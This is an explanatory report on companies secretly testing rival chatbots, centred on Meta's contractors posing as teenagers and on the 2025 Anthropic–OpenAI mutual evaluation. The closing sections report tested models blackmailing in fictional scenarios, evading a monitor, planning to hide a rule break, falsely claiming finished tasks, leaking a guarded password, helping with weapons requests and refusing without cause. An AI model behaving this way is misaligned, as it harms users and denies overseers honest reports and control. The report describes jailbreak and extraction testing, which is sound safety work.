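# Secret testing of other companies' AI models, and what companies should disclose about it

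## Testing a rival's AI model, and what can be kept secret about it

Covert testing of an AI model means testing it while hiding from its owner who is testing, that a test is under way, or both. AI companies want to know whether a competitor's chatbot writes better code than their own, gives in more easily to dangerous requests, or answers children more carefully. Much of this testing needs no permission. Anyone who opens an account can use a chatbot, and the company that owns it (the target company) cannot easily tell a competitor from a customer.

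Secret testing of rivals' AI models became a public issue in June 2026, when WIRED reported that Meta's contractors had posed as teenagers on three other companies' chatbots without those companies' knowledge, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. Should a company disclose that it has tested a rival's model? What do laws, contracts and professional standards already require of testers? And who could hold a tester to account when the company with the most reason to complain may never learn of the test? The answers depend on how the tester gained access to the model, what the tester wanted from it, and which facts were hidden from whom, none of which the phrase "secret testing" makes clear.

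### How one company reaches another's model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product built around a model. The two can behave differently because the product may add standing instructions that the user never sees, filters that block some answers, or stricter rules for minors. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), a Canadian research centre, also distinguishes the two. It counts the safeguards inside the model as one of three levels at which safety operates, and it tests both the public app and the underlying model.

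The simplest way to test a rival's model is through its public app. The tester opens an account, types a prompt (the text sent to the model) and reads the reply, as a customer would. This shows what real users get, including any rules that depend on age. To see how the app treats a fifteen-year-old, the tester may need a dummy account, which is an account opened for testing with invented details, such as an age of fifteen. Opening any account means accepting the terms of service, the contract between the user and the company, which may forbid some kinds of testing or use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that these terms often prohibit research into a model's safety, which leaves researchers open to a ban or even legal action.

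Testers who need to send many prompts use the application programming interface, or API, a paid channel through which a program sends prompts and collects replies. A script can put ten thousand questions to a model overnight. The replies may lack the layers that the app adds, so API results do not establish how the app behaves. The target company also runs the computers on which the API operates, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that it could in principle watch everything a tester does there. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts and replies, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside testers get this option and whether anyone could check that a developer keeps the promise.

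Some developers publish their models' weights. A rival can then download the model and test it on its own machines. The developer doesn't see the prompts, so the tester doesn't need a false account. Disguise matters for models whose weights are private, including those behind the best-known commercial chatbots.

Testing in secret also limits what a tester can learn. With black-box access, a tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. With white-box access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it, a tester can inspect the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity. Outsiders mostly get black-box access, at the developer's discretion. A covert tester cannot ask for more access, or ask which version of the model replied, without identifying itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several obstacles for evaluators, including model updates in the middle of a test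 and providers that substitute a weaker model under heavy load without telling anyone. Such changes can distort a secret comparison of two chatbots in ways that asking the target company might have cleared up.

The alternative is testing by agreement, where the developer knows the tester and the two sign a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four things for the contract to cover: what the tester may access, how it must handle security and information, how it stays independent and avoids conflicts of interest, and what legal protection it has. That protection can include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban testers who keep to stated rules. A covert tester has no such agreement, only the target company's terms of service, which it may be breaking.

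Most writing on outside testing is about third-party evaluators, meaning bodies other than the developer that test the developer's model. A rival company technically fits that definition. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer under assessment or whoever supplies the testing infrastructure. A rival could meet much of that definition and still be a poor judge, because it profits when the target company's model does badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* values third-party evaluators partly because they have no commercial ties to developers.

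### One prompt, three purposes

Benchmarking means asking several AI systems the same questions and comparing their answers. Red teaming means trying to make a system give answers or take actions that its safeguards should prevent. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two by their inputs: a benchmark uses a fixed set of questions, typically asked by a machine, while a red team adapts its inputs and works against the system. Both are types of evaluation, which means any systematic assessment of an AI system.

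Distillation is training one model on the answers of another. A company that distils a rival's model wants to reproduce that model's behaviour in its own product, so it has little need to learn how well the model behaves. Leading laboratories also routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Another attraction, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, is that a developer can pick which skills to transfer by choosing what to ask and how often. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, accepts distillation that the model's owner authorises but warns that adversarial distillation can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures.

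An invented example is the prompt "I'm 15 and want to lose five kilos before the holidays. How little can I eat?" A company that benchmarks might send it to four chatbots and score the replies against the same criteria. A red team might send it to see whether the chatbot will give a child a starvation diet, and try again with a story about a school project if the first attempt fails. A company that distils might collect the reply as one of many thousands of examples for training its own model to talk to worried teenagers. A 15-year-old might send it because she wants to know the answer. The prompt would look the same in the target company's records in all four cases.

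Anthropic says that a single distillation prompt may look harmless, and that the activity can be recognised only from the pattern, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations on one request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the abilities most useful for training. That pattern is good evidence of an organised effort but weaker evidence that the effort is distillation, since a large benchmark also sends repetitive questions in bulk. If a tester spreads those questions over many dummy accounts, the traffic will look a lot like distillation.

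*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy research institute IAPS, distinguishes attacks by intent: the attacker means to extract a model's capabilities in breach of the provider's terms. But a server log does not record intent, and intent can change. A company can collect answers to compare chatbots, keep them, and train a model on them a year later. Anthropic sells the kind of model that others want to copy, so it has an interest in reading an ambiguous pattern as theft, while a tester has the opposite interest. Neither company's word is enough without some record of what the tester planned and what it did with the replies.

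### Six things a tester can hide

A tester can hide any of six facts, and can disclose some of them while hiding the rest.

1. That the programme exists. The programme is the standing arrangement behind the individual tests: the budget, the contractors, the lists of questions. A company can reveal it without spoiling any test by giving notice of the programme, a public statement that it carries out secret tests, without saying when or from which accounts.

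2. The tester's identity. Dummy accounts hide it, and so do contractors or resellers who stand between the company and its target. A tester can invent a teenage user and still register the account under its employer's name, or write as an adult and conceal the employer, and the target company may mind one of these much more than the other. Concealment can also fail. Anthropic mentions IP addresses (the network addresses from which requests arrive), the technical data that accompanies each request, and shared payment methods among the clues that connect accounts to an organisation.

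3. The timing. A developer that knows the date can prepare, and Bucknall and colleagues note that it may have a commercial incentive to show testers a different version of the model from the one it sells. Hiding the date from the company does not hide the test from the model, however. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so the prompts have to look ordinary too.

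4. The questions. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons to keep them private. Questions that leak into a model's training data stop measuring ability, because the model may have seen the answers. A developer that knows the method or the scoring can tune its model to the test. And some questions, on cyberattacks for example, contain information that could do harm in the wrong hands. In a test through the app or the API the questions reach the target company's servers whatever the tester does. The tester can only hide which of the incoming messages are the questions.

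5. The findings. These are the scores, the collected replies and any flaws that came to light. Secrecy here can affect people who had no part in the test: if a tester learns that a rival's chatbot gives dangerous advice and keeps quiet, the company that could fix it may go on not knowing.

6. The use made of them. A company might use a rival's answers to improve its own safeguards, to brief its executives, to write advertisements, to supply a regulator, or to train a model. Outsiders will find this the hardest of the six to check, since it happens inside the tester's own offices.

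A company that publishes a table of its rivals' scores without explaining its method has disclosed its findings and, by implication, its testing programme, but not its questions. A company that announces only the programme has kept the other five facts secret. The case for secrecy also varies among the six facts. A tester hides its identity and timing so that the target company treats it like any other user, and that reason no longer applies once the test ends. The questions can be worth keeping secret for longer if the tester means to ask them again. It is hard to see how hiding what the results are used for would make any test more accurate.

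### Who might learn of a test, and when

The target company, regulators, the public and the workers who do the testing all have a stake in knowing about a secret test. The target company can fix the problems the test finds. A regulator, meaning a public authority with powers over the tester, the target company or both, can compel answers that neither company would volunteer. The public includes the people who use the chatbot. The workers write the prompts and read the replies, but they may not know which company wants the test or why.

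What each party can do with the information depends on when it arrives.

| Recipient | Before the test | During the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target company | Can agree, object or set terms, and can also prepare its model | Can fix an urgent flaw at once, or close the accounts | Can fix flaws and dispute the findings, but can no longer refuse |
| Regulator | Can keep a confidential record of the plan | Can tell a test from an attack if the target company complains | Can compare the findings and their use with the plan |
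| Public | Can learn that secret tests take place | Can do little, and the news may spoil the test | Can judge the method and the results |
| Workers | Can turn the work down, or prepare for distressing material | Can raise concerns and ask for support | Can learn what their work was for |

Disclosure after the test means telling the target company, an authority or the public once testing has finished. In coordinated disclosure, the tester first reports a flaw privately to the company that can fix it and publishes later, usually by a set deadline. The tester can send the private report before the test ends, and if the flaw endangers users, there is a strong case for reporting it the day it is found.

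Telling a company about a test is different from asking its permission. A tester can announce that it will examine a rival's chatbot in the spring, without naming the accounts it will use, and go ahead even if the rival objects. The rival then knows who is testing and roughly when, but it has not consented. The test remains covert as long as the rival cannot tell which conversations are part of it.

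Bucknall and colleagues consider two arguments for more openness about evaluation methods. The first is that openness lets other people check an evaluation's quality. They find this compelling, but say the degree of openness can vary with the sensitivity of the subject. The second is that a developer that understands the method can help the evaluator find more, since it often knows its model best. They reply that close collaboration reduces independence, and that evaluators could get many of its benefits from deeper access to the model instead. They were writing about evaluators who work by agreement with the developer. Between competitors, the second argument is much weaker, because the target company has little reason to help a rival find its faults and the rival has little reason to trust the help. The first is stronger, because readers have good grounds to doubt a company's claims about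 its competitor when nobody else can see how it got the result.

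## Meta's Cannes project: contractors posing as teenagers on rival chatbots

On 30 June 2026, WIRED published an investigation into a Meta project known internally as Cannes. Hundreds of contractors had opened accounts as under-18s on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. They asked these rival chatbots about suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders and recorded the answers. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, WIRED drew on internal documents and interviews with five people familiar with the project. Meta did not deny the work and defended it as ordinary safety testing.

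Nearly all public information about Cannes comes from that one investigation, and some retellings contain mistakes. NDTV Profit's *Meta Contractors Pose As Teens To Test ChatGPT, Gemini* says the contractors used "18 dummy accounts", a garbled reference to accounts for under-18s. IBTimes UK's *Meta Secretly Paid Workers to Pose as Teenagers to Target Rival AI* says a spreadsheet contained "nearly 38,000" prompts, when it contained 3,748. Outsiders cannot inspect the documents or question the anonymous sources, but Meta's reply is evidence that the testing took place, because the company argued about what the testing meant and did not dispute that it happened.

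### What the contractors did

Covalen, the firm that managed Cannes, is an outsourcing company with a large operation in Dublin. Its staff moderate content and train AI models, and Meta is its major client, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector* (2026). Some of their regular work closely resembled Cannes, but it tested Meta's own system rather than other companies' products. OKdiario's *Meta acelera con la IA y prescinde de cientos que la entrenaron*, a Spanish article about job cuts at Covalen, describes teams writing prompts meant to make Meta's system produce forbidden content, to test its filters.

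The contractors opened dummy accounts with birth dates that made the users minors, sent the chatbots prewritten prompts and sometimes images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets for analysis. The Next Web reports that one spreadsheet listed the invented teenagers' names, throwaway email addresses, passwords and birth dates. The addresses came from Gmail and Outlook, according to ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors, discuss drugs and sex* (2026). Google, which runs Gmail, was one of the companies under test.

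Contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts in a single round that ended in August 2025. A separate spreadsheet that WIRED saw contained 3,748 prompts. The larger figure could count the same question several times if the contractors put it to all three chatbots. Neither Mint nor The Next Web explains how the two figures relate or gives a total for the project, which was still active on 21 April 2026.

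Hundreds of the 3,748 prompts dealt with suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more with eating disorders. At least 239, about 6 per cent, concerned sex or romance. Others dealt with drugs or contained racial slurs and profanity. Many were written as if by a child in distress: a 13-year-old, pregnant by an adult neighbour, who asked where to get abortion pills; a girl who wanted to hide bulimia from her parents; a fifth-grader (a child of ten or eleven) who described a classmate with a gun pointed at his mouth. The contractors also sent pictures of pills, knives and nooses, and a medical illustration of a gynaecological procedure. Some prompts were in languages other than English. One, in French, mentioned Jamey Rodemeyer, a bisexual teenager who killed himself after being bullied, and invited the chatbot to agree that he might still be alive if he had been straight.

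The right reply depends on the prompt. A chatbot should refuse to help a girl conceal bulimia, but a flat refusal would be a bad reply to the fifth-grader, who needs to be told to get help at once. Counting refusals would therefore be a poor way to score the replies, and it is not publicly known how Covalen or Meta scored them. ThePrint, citing the project's description, reports that the aim was to get the chatbots to give responses they are not supposed to give a minor. Cannes seems to have combined red teaming, which has that aim, with benchmarking, which uses a prepared list of prompts.

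The method also had limits as a test of child safety. Prewritten messages show how a chatbot reacts to a sudden, alarming question, but some of the deaths behind public concern about chatbots followed much longer exchanges. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* mentions a 14-year-old who took his own life after months of intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and a 23-year-old who died after ChatGPT reportedly validated his suicidal thoughts over several hours. If the Cannes contractors sent one prompt at a time, as the reported routine suggests, they would have learned little about how chatbots fail in long conversations.

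Character.AI also changed during the project. The Next Web notes that it has barred under-18s from open-ended chat since late 2025. The big August round came before that change. By April 2026, an account with a teenager's birth date should have had no open-ended chat to test, so any Character.AI results from the two dates would come from very different services.

### "Industry-standard practice"

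A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that testing and benchmarking chatbot responses, with the aim of safe and age-appropriate experiences, was "a responsible, industry-standard practice", and that anyone who suggested otherwise misunderstood how technology companies refine their systems. Meta also said that it does not train its models on the results of benchmarking competitors. Covalen gave WIRED no comment, but in an internal document it described the project as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" that delivered "critical datasets for model ...".

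The project can be partly defended, because children use these chatbots whatever the age limits. The Decoder cites a report by Internet Matters, a British organisation, which found that 64 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, and that 58 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 used them despite a minimum age of 13. Someone should find out how the chatbots answer children, and an account with an adult's birth date won't show that. Meta also had its own reason to study how other companies handled the problem. An internal document had revealed that its chatbot guidelines once allowed romantic and sexualised conversations with minors, and the company later barred teenagers from using its AI characters.

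Rumman Chowdhury, founder and head of Humane Intelligence, a company that works on ethical AI development, reviewed a sample of the prompts and a summary of the project for WIRED. She accepted that a large set of youth-safety prompts could help people compare chatbots' safeguards. But she said that a months-long, large-scale project that appeared to be designed to break rivals' rules through "dummy accounts masquerading as children" was outside what people in the field usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. She said Cannes differed from publicly known safety benchmarks in its scale, its lack of transparency, and because Meta had not told the rival companies.

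Meta defended testing rivals' chatbots in general, which few people would call improper. Chowdhury was talking about the false child accounts and the silence afterwards, and Meta mentioned neither in its statement to WIRED. To show that those practices are also standard, Meta would have to point to other companies that do the same. The nearest published comparison is in The Next Web, which cites a Business Insider report that contractors working on Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, compared its answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote Bard's to match or beat them. That supports the claim that companies study each other's answers, but it doesn't involve posing as children.

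Chowdhury also called Cannes a "governance gray zone where safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". The published facts support the claim of a gray zone better than the claim of a cover, which would require Meta to have had another purpose. The documents WIRED reviewed do not show how Meta used the answers or whether it used them at all. Meta's account and its critics' account can both be true, although The Next Web concludes otherwise. A company might use the same spreadsheet to make its chatbot kinder to a suicidal teenager and to find out where a competitor's product is weak.

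### What the workers feared

The former contractors who spoke to WIRED asked for anonymity because they did not have permission to talk. One said that everyone they knew on the project had been "completely gobsmacked" by some of the text, and recalled thinking "surely we are going to get in trouble for doing this?" Another questioned, as outside critics have, whether the work amounted to secretly collecting material from rival systems to benefit Meta's own products.

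The most serious worry was legal. One former worker said colleagues feared that a chatbot might respond to a prompt about a minor with child sexual abuse material. The contractor who wrote the prompt would then have helped to generate the material, and would have preserved it by copying the reply into a spreadsheet.

WIRED showed examples to two lawyers who specialise in online speech, who thought the material did not amount to soliciting child sexual abuse material or to illegal obscenity. If the examples were typical, that is reassuring about the prompts. It is less reassuring about the chatbots' replies, which were what the workers feared, because a lawful prompt can produce a reply that nobody should store. Only someone with the full spreadsheets could tell whether that happened in a round of more than 45,000 prompts.

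The workers bore a risk that the companies did not, because they read the prompts, saw the images and handled the chatbots' replies. Facebook moderators had already sued Meta over the trauma of filtering graphic material, and the company settled with them in 2020, IBTimes UK notes. Many of the people who could explain Cannes may be leaving. In late April 2026, days after the last known activity on the project, Covalen confirmed that it had begun consulting staff in Dublin about redundancies. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, understood that 720 roles were at risk. No published report connects the cuts with Cannes.

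### What the three companies replied

The target companies reacted in different ways, and some summaries make them sound more united than they were.

Character.AI gave the strongest response. A spokesperson said that the company had not authorised the testing and that the conduct WIRED described broke its policies. The spokesperson called the "alleged action" a violation of the terms of service and of the characters and worlds that users had created, an accusation that depends on WIRED's account being right.

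OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company was "looking into the issue" and declined to comment further. The Next Web's statement that none of the three companies authorised the work may well be correct, but OpenAI did not say so in its published reply.

Google said that it had not approved the testing and did not know its purpose. It also said that its review of sample prompts provided by WIRED suggested that Gemini had responded in line with its safety policies. Mint and The Decoder both report that Google lacked the information to say whether the activity had violated its terms. The Next Web leaves that out and lists Google among three "not happy" rivals whose terms all bar such testing. WIRED judged that Cannes appeared to conflict with all three companies' terms, and Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, a report for the technology site eWeek,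 takes a similar view. Of the three companies, however, only Character.AI publicly complained that the testing had broken its terms.

Because Meta kept the testing secret, Google could check only the handful of prompts a reporter had sent it. Meta had the rest of the prompts and the replies, and Google would have had to find any failures on those by itself. The same goes for OpenAI and Character.AI. WIRED's article came out ten months after the August round ended.

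### What Meta hid from the target companies

Of the six facts that a tester can hide, Meta hid all six from the target companies while Cannes was running.

| Fact | How it stayed hidden | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| That the programme existed | Meta gave no notice of the programme | Its name, its contractor, its targets and the size of one round |
| The tester's identity | Invented teenagers held the accounts, and Covalen stood between them and Meta | That Covalen ran the accounts for Meta |
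| The timing | The companies had no warning of any round | One round ended in August 2025; work continued until at least 21 April 2026 |
| The questions | They arrived among ordinary users' messages | Some examples, and a rough breakdown of one spreadsheet |
| The findings | Meta sent the target companies no results | Very little: a few reported refusals and Google's view of a sample |
| The use of the findings | Meta made no statement until WIRED asked | Meta's denial that it trains models on competitor benchmarking |

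Wanting its testers to be treated like any other user could explain why Meta used false profiles and gave no warning, but not why it kept quiet about a round that had ended. Meta could have told each company which kinds of message had drawn a dangerous reply while keeping the accounts and exact questions secret for later rounds. It could also have published its findings, as a campaign group did after posing as 13-year-olds on a chatbot.

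Unlike the companies, the workers knew about the programme, its client, its dates and its questions, because they were carrying it out. But the contractor who suspected Meta of collecting rivals' material did not know what it would do with the answers. It is not publicly known whether Meta told any regulator. The word "compliance" in Covalen's document could mean that somebody at Meta needed the results to satisfy a rule, but it could equally refer to the company's own policies.

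The leaked material includes the benchmark's questions but not its scores, which would be more useful. In one of the few publicly known replies, a chatbot refused to tell a user posing as a high-school student where to get cocaine. Nobody outside Meta and Covalen can say which of the three chatbots handled questions about suicide or eating disorders best, or whether any did badly enough that parents should know.

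### How Meta used the answers

This is the largest gap, because the case for and against Cannes depends on it. Meta's only public answer is a denial about training. If accurate, the denial rules out distillation, but outsiders cannot check it. The spreadsheets paired prompts with replies, as distillation data does, but that format is consistent with either account.

Meta's denial leaves out many possible uses of the rivals' answers. Ticong points out that the answers could show Meta when other systems refuse, when they redirect a user to help and when their safeguards fail, and that a company could study them to shape its internal rules. The Bard example suggests a harder case. If a contractor reads ChatGPT's reply to a frightened child and then writes a better one for Meta's chatbot to learn from, the rival's text never enters the training data but still influences the result. Meta's one-sentence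 denial does not make clear whether it would count that as training on competitor benchmarking.

On 16 July 2026, soon after WIRED's report, Meta announced that it would alert parents when teenagers raised suicide or self-harm with its AI, according to The Irish Times' *Meta to alert parents if teens ask AI chat bots about suicide* (2026). The Cannes prompts covered the same topics, so the change is consistent with the project having a real safety purpose. But this is weak evidence, because Meta was under pressure from many sources that summer over teenagers and chatbots, and The Irish Times does not connect the announcement with Cannes.

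### Since WIRED's report

No regulator, legislature or court appears to have taken public action over Cannes in the months after June 2026, and none of the three target companies appears to have announced any. Some may have acted privately, since agencies often investigate without saying so and companies can settle a dispute over terms of service by letter. OpenAI does not seem to have announced the outcome of looking into the issue.

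The quiet about Cannes comes despite official interest in Meta and children. In September 2025, while Cannes was under way, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI and child safety that covered Meta, OpenAI and Google among others, as The Next Web reports. In August 2026 Senator Warner (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about paid adverts on its platforms that used images of children to lead to sexually explicit content. The same month Meta agreed to pay a coalition of US states up to $16.7 billion and to restrict how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission then pressed Meta to protect children in Europe at least as well, according to Diena.lt's *Po susitarimo JAV, ES reikalauja, kad „Meta“ apsaugotų ir Europos vaikus*, a Lithuanian report. These actions all concerned young people on Meta's own services. It is less obvious which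 authority ought to take up Cannes, which involved invented children on other companies' services.

Lawsuits can still make test results public. New Mexico's suit against Meta over the safety of children on its platforms revealed the results of Meta's internal tests of its own chatbots. In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including internal reports, and what the lawyers use at trial usually becomes public. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, but ties the order to evidence about Meta's social apps and does not mention the chatbot tests.

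The Cannes results might come out in the same way, but probably in a case against another company. Mills reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached minors towards self-harm, and that Texas filed its own suit on 23 October. In a round of testing that ended more than a year earlier, Meta's contractors had asked ChatGPT about self-harm from accounts registered to minors and saved its replies. Depending on their content, those replies could help either side. Meta is not a party to the cases as Mills describes them, so lawyers would have to seek the spreadsheets from it as a third party, and before 30 June 2026 they would not have known the spreadsheets existed.

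## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models by agreement, 2025

In August 2025, the month the largest known round of Cannes ended, two of Meta's competitors published the results of tests they had run on each other's models with permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tested four of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had tested two of Anthropic's. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

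### The terms of the exchange

Anthropic ran its tests in June and early July 2025. Each company used the public API to test models the other already had on sale. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which it understood to be a fair sample of OpenAI's most widely used models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies have since released newer models, so the results are mainly useful as evidence of what this kind of testing can find.

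Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model and would have blocked the test questions. iAfrica, a technology news site, described this as access to versions of the models with "fewer built-in safeguards", which is slightly misleading. The two reports mention only external filters, so the models still had whatever caution the companies had trained into them. Ordinary customers, and covert testers posing as them, do not get this access.

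Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings about the models will not apply to ChatGPT, one of the apps that the Cannes contractors tested. Neither report lists the treatment of children among its main subjects, so Meta would not have learned what it says it wanted to know from the exchange.

The companies showed each other their results before publishing, to reduce the chance of a major misunderstanding.

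### What Anthropic found

Anthropic tested for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. Its tests covered sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users too readily), help with harmful requests, self-preservation, whistleblowing, and the ability to get around human oversight.

An automated auditor, a variant of Claude Opus 4, did much of the work by playing the user and inventing situations for the other model to deal with. It started from 250 short instructions. The published scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Opus 4 also did the scoring, and the name of the model being graded was hidden unless that model named itself. One competitor's model therefore both asked the questions and graded the answers, and hiding the names does not remove every bias this could cause.

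Bowman and colleagues judged o3 to be as well behaved as Anthropic's best models, or better, on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. When their system prompts encouraged it, they helped simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear materials, make methamphetamine or plan an attack on a sporting event, usually after just a plain request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more.

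o3, the better-behaved model, also refused more often without good reason. It got a high score for unjustified refusals in about 4 per cent of conversations, against less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so these figures are not estimates of how often customers meet such refusals.

In fictional scenarios that Anthropic had built to tempt models into harmful acts, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to alter the scenarios to make them work with these two models, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other models. It had also designed the scenarios around Claude's known faults. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that such behaviour can occur and advise against using them to rank models.

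Anthropic's testing software also put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage. Most of its tests used a text-only setup made for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, almost certainly because of that setup. In another test, models had to complete a harmful task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded far more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns.

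That reasoning is the text some models produce before they answer. Anthropic could not run tests that depended on reading it, but OpenAI's report includes passages of Opus 4's reasoning.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI tested whether Claude prioritized its instructions correctly and resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. It also tested whether Claude invented facts or schemed by deceiving people or secretly working against their goals.

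The two companies' models differed most on tests for hallucinations, or invented facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. On one set of short factual questions, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones than the Claude models. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models, so which company did better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. OpenAI had turned off web browsing to make the test harder, and all the models do extremely well on such questions with browsing on.

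Claude did better at keeping secrets. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test in which a user tries to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions. In one example from a harder version, Opus 4 identified the trick in its reasoning and concluded that it should return an empty reply, but then repeated the password while explaining this.

The jailbreak test shows how easily a tester can be unfair to a rival by accident. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, disguised in roughly 20 ways, and an automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to miss refusals that were not blunt. In one prompt, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 told him to apply the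 same lawful criteria to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a failure.

To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. In one, the model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. The two companies' models scored almost the same, even though the scenarios had been written to catch an OpenAI model. In some runs, the model's reasoning included a statement that the situation looked like a test, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

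OpenAI says it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knows its own models far better and has more access to them. Both reports are more useful for the faults they describe than for how they rank the models.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after Anthropic had finished its tests but before either report came out, news broke that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes him as calling this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that those terms forbid customers to use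 the models to develop competing products.

OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. The Cannes prompts also covered some of these sensitive subjects. OpenAI told WIRED that its use was "industry standard". It said it respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, according to The American Bazaar. A year later, Meta used almost the same words to defend Cannes, in which it had tested models from OpenAI and other companies.

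Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", which it, like OpenAI, called standard practice in the industry. The two companies agreed that developers may test each other's models but disagreed about what OpenAI had been doing. Press accounts differ on what OpenAI was accused of. Crouse writes that the engineers used Claude Code to test GPT-5. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* says that programmers allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models, and iAfrica mentions the use of Claude data for competitive purposes. The published accounts contain too little evidence to choose between these accusations.

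The episode partly supports Meta's defence, because two leading developers have publicly called it normal to benchmark a rival. But they meant access that the rival grants and can withdraw, and nobody accused OpenAI of inventing users. Anthropic's promise also lets it decide which uses count as safety testing, which would be a poor arrangement for a tester whose results embarrassed the company.

### What the agreement bought and what it cost

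The agreement let each company get past the other's filters and run tests for which an unannounced tester might have lost its account. Each company also gave its findings directly to the people who could act on them. Anthropic said that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, had made significant progress on misuse, and OpenAI said much the same of its own next model, GPT-5. The tests may not have caused these improvements, because OpenAI also said that Anthropic's findings generally matched work it already had under way.

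Exchanging drafts let each company point out mistakes before publication, though neither report identifies a mistake that the other company caught. The best-documented correction, to the jailbreak grader, came from OpenAI checking its own work. A covert tester could also check its own work, but it could not ask the target company whether the testing software was handling the model properly, a problem that distorted several of Anthropic's tests.

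The drawback of testing by agreement was that each company knew the other was testing its models. The models were already on public sale, so the companies had less scope to prepare them than they would with unreleased models, but the reader still has to trust that each company supplied the model it was selling.

Both companies also had to agree to the exchange, which is probably the bigger limitation. A developer can decline if it expects to do badly, or stop if it falls out with its partner. The reports were still fairly frank. Anthropic published an example of GPT-4.1 explaining how to weaponise anthrax, and OpenAI published reasoning in which Opus 4 planned how to avoid admitting that it had broken a rule.

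### Talks in 2026

Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, hoped such exchanges would become a "regular practice", iAfrica reports. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, also wanted rival laboratories to test each other's models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. In Anthropic's report, however, Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exchanges to remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would reach more developers.

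As of November 2026, rival developers do not appear to have published a second exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal for one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (September 2026). According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, lawyers for the two companies had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Under the proposed terms, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data. That last promise looks like a safeguard against distillation.

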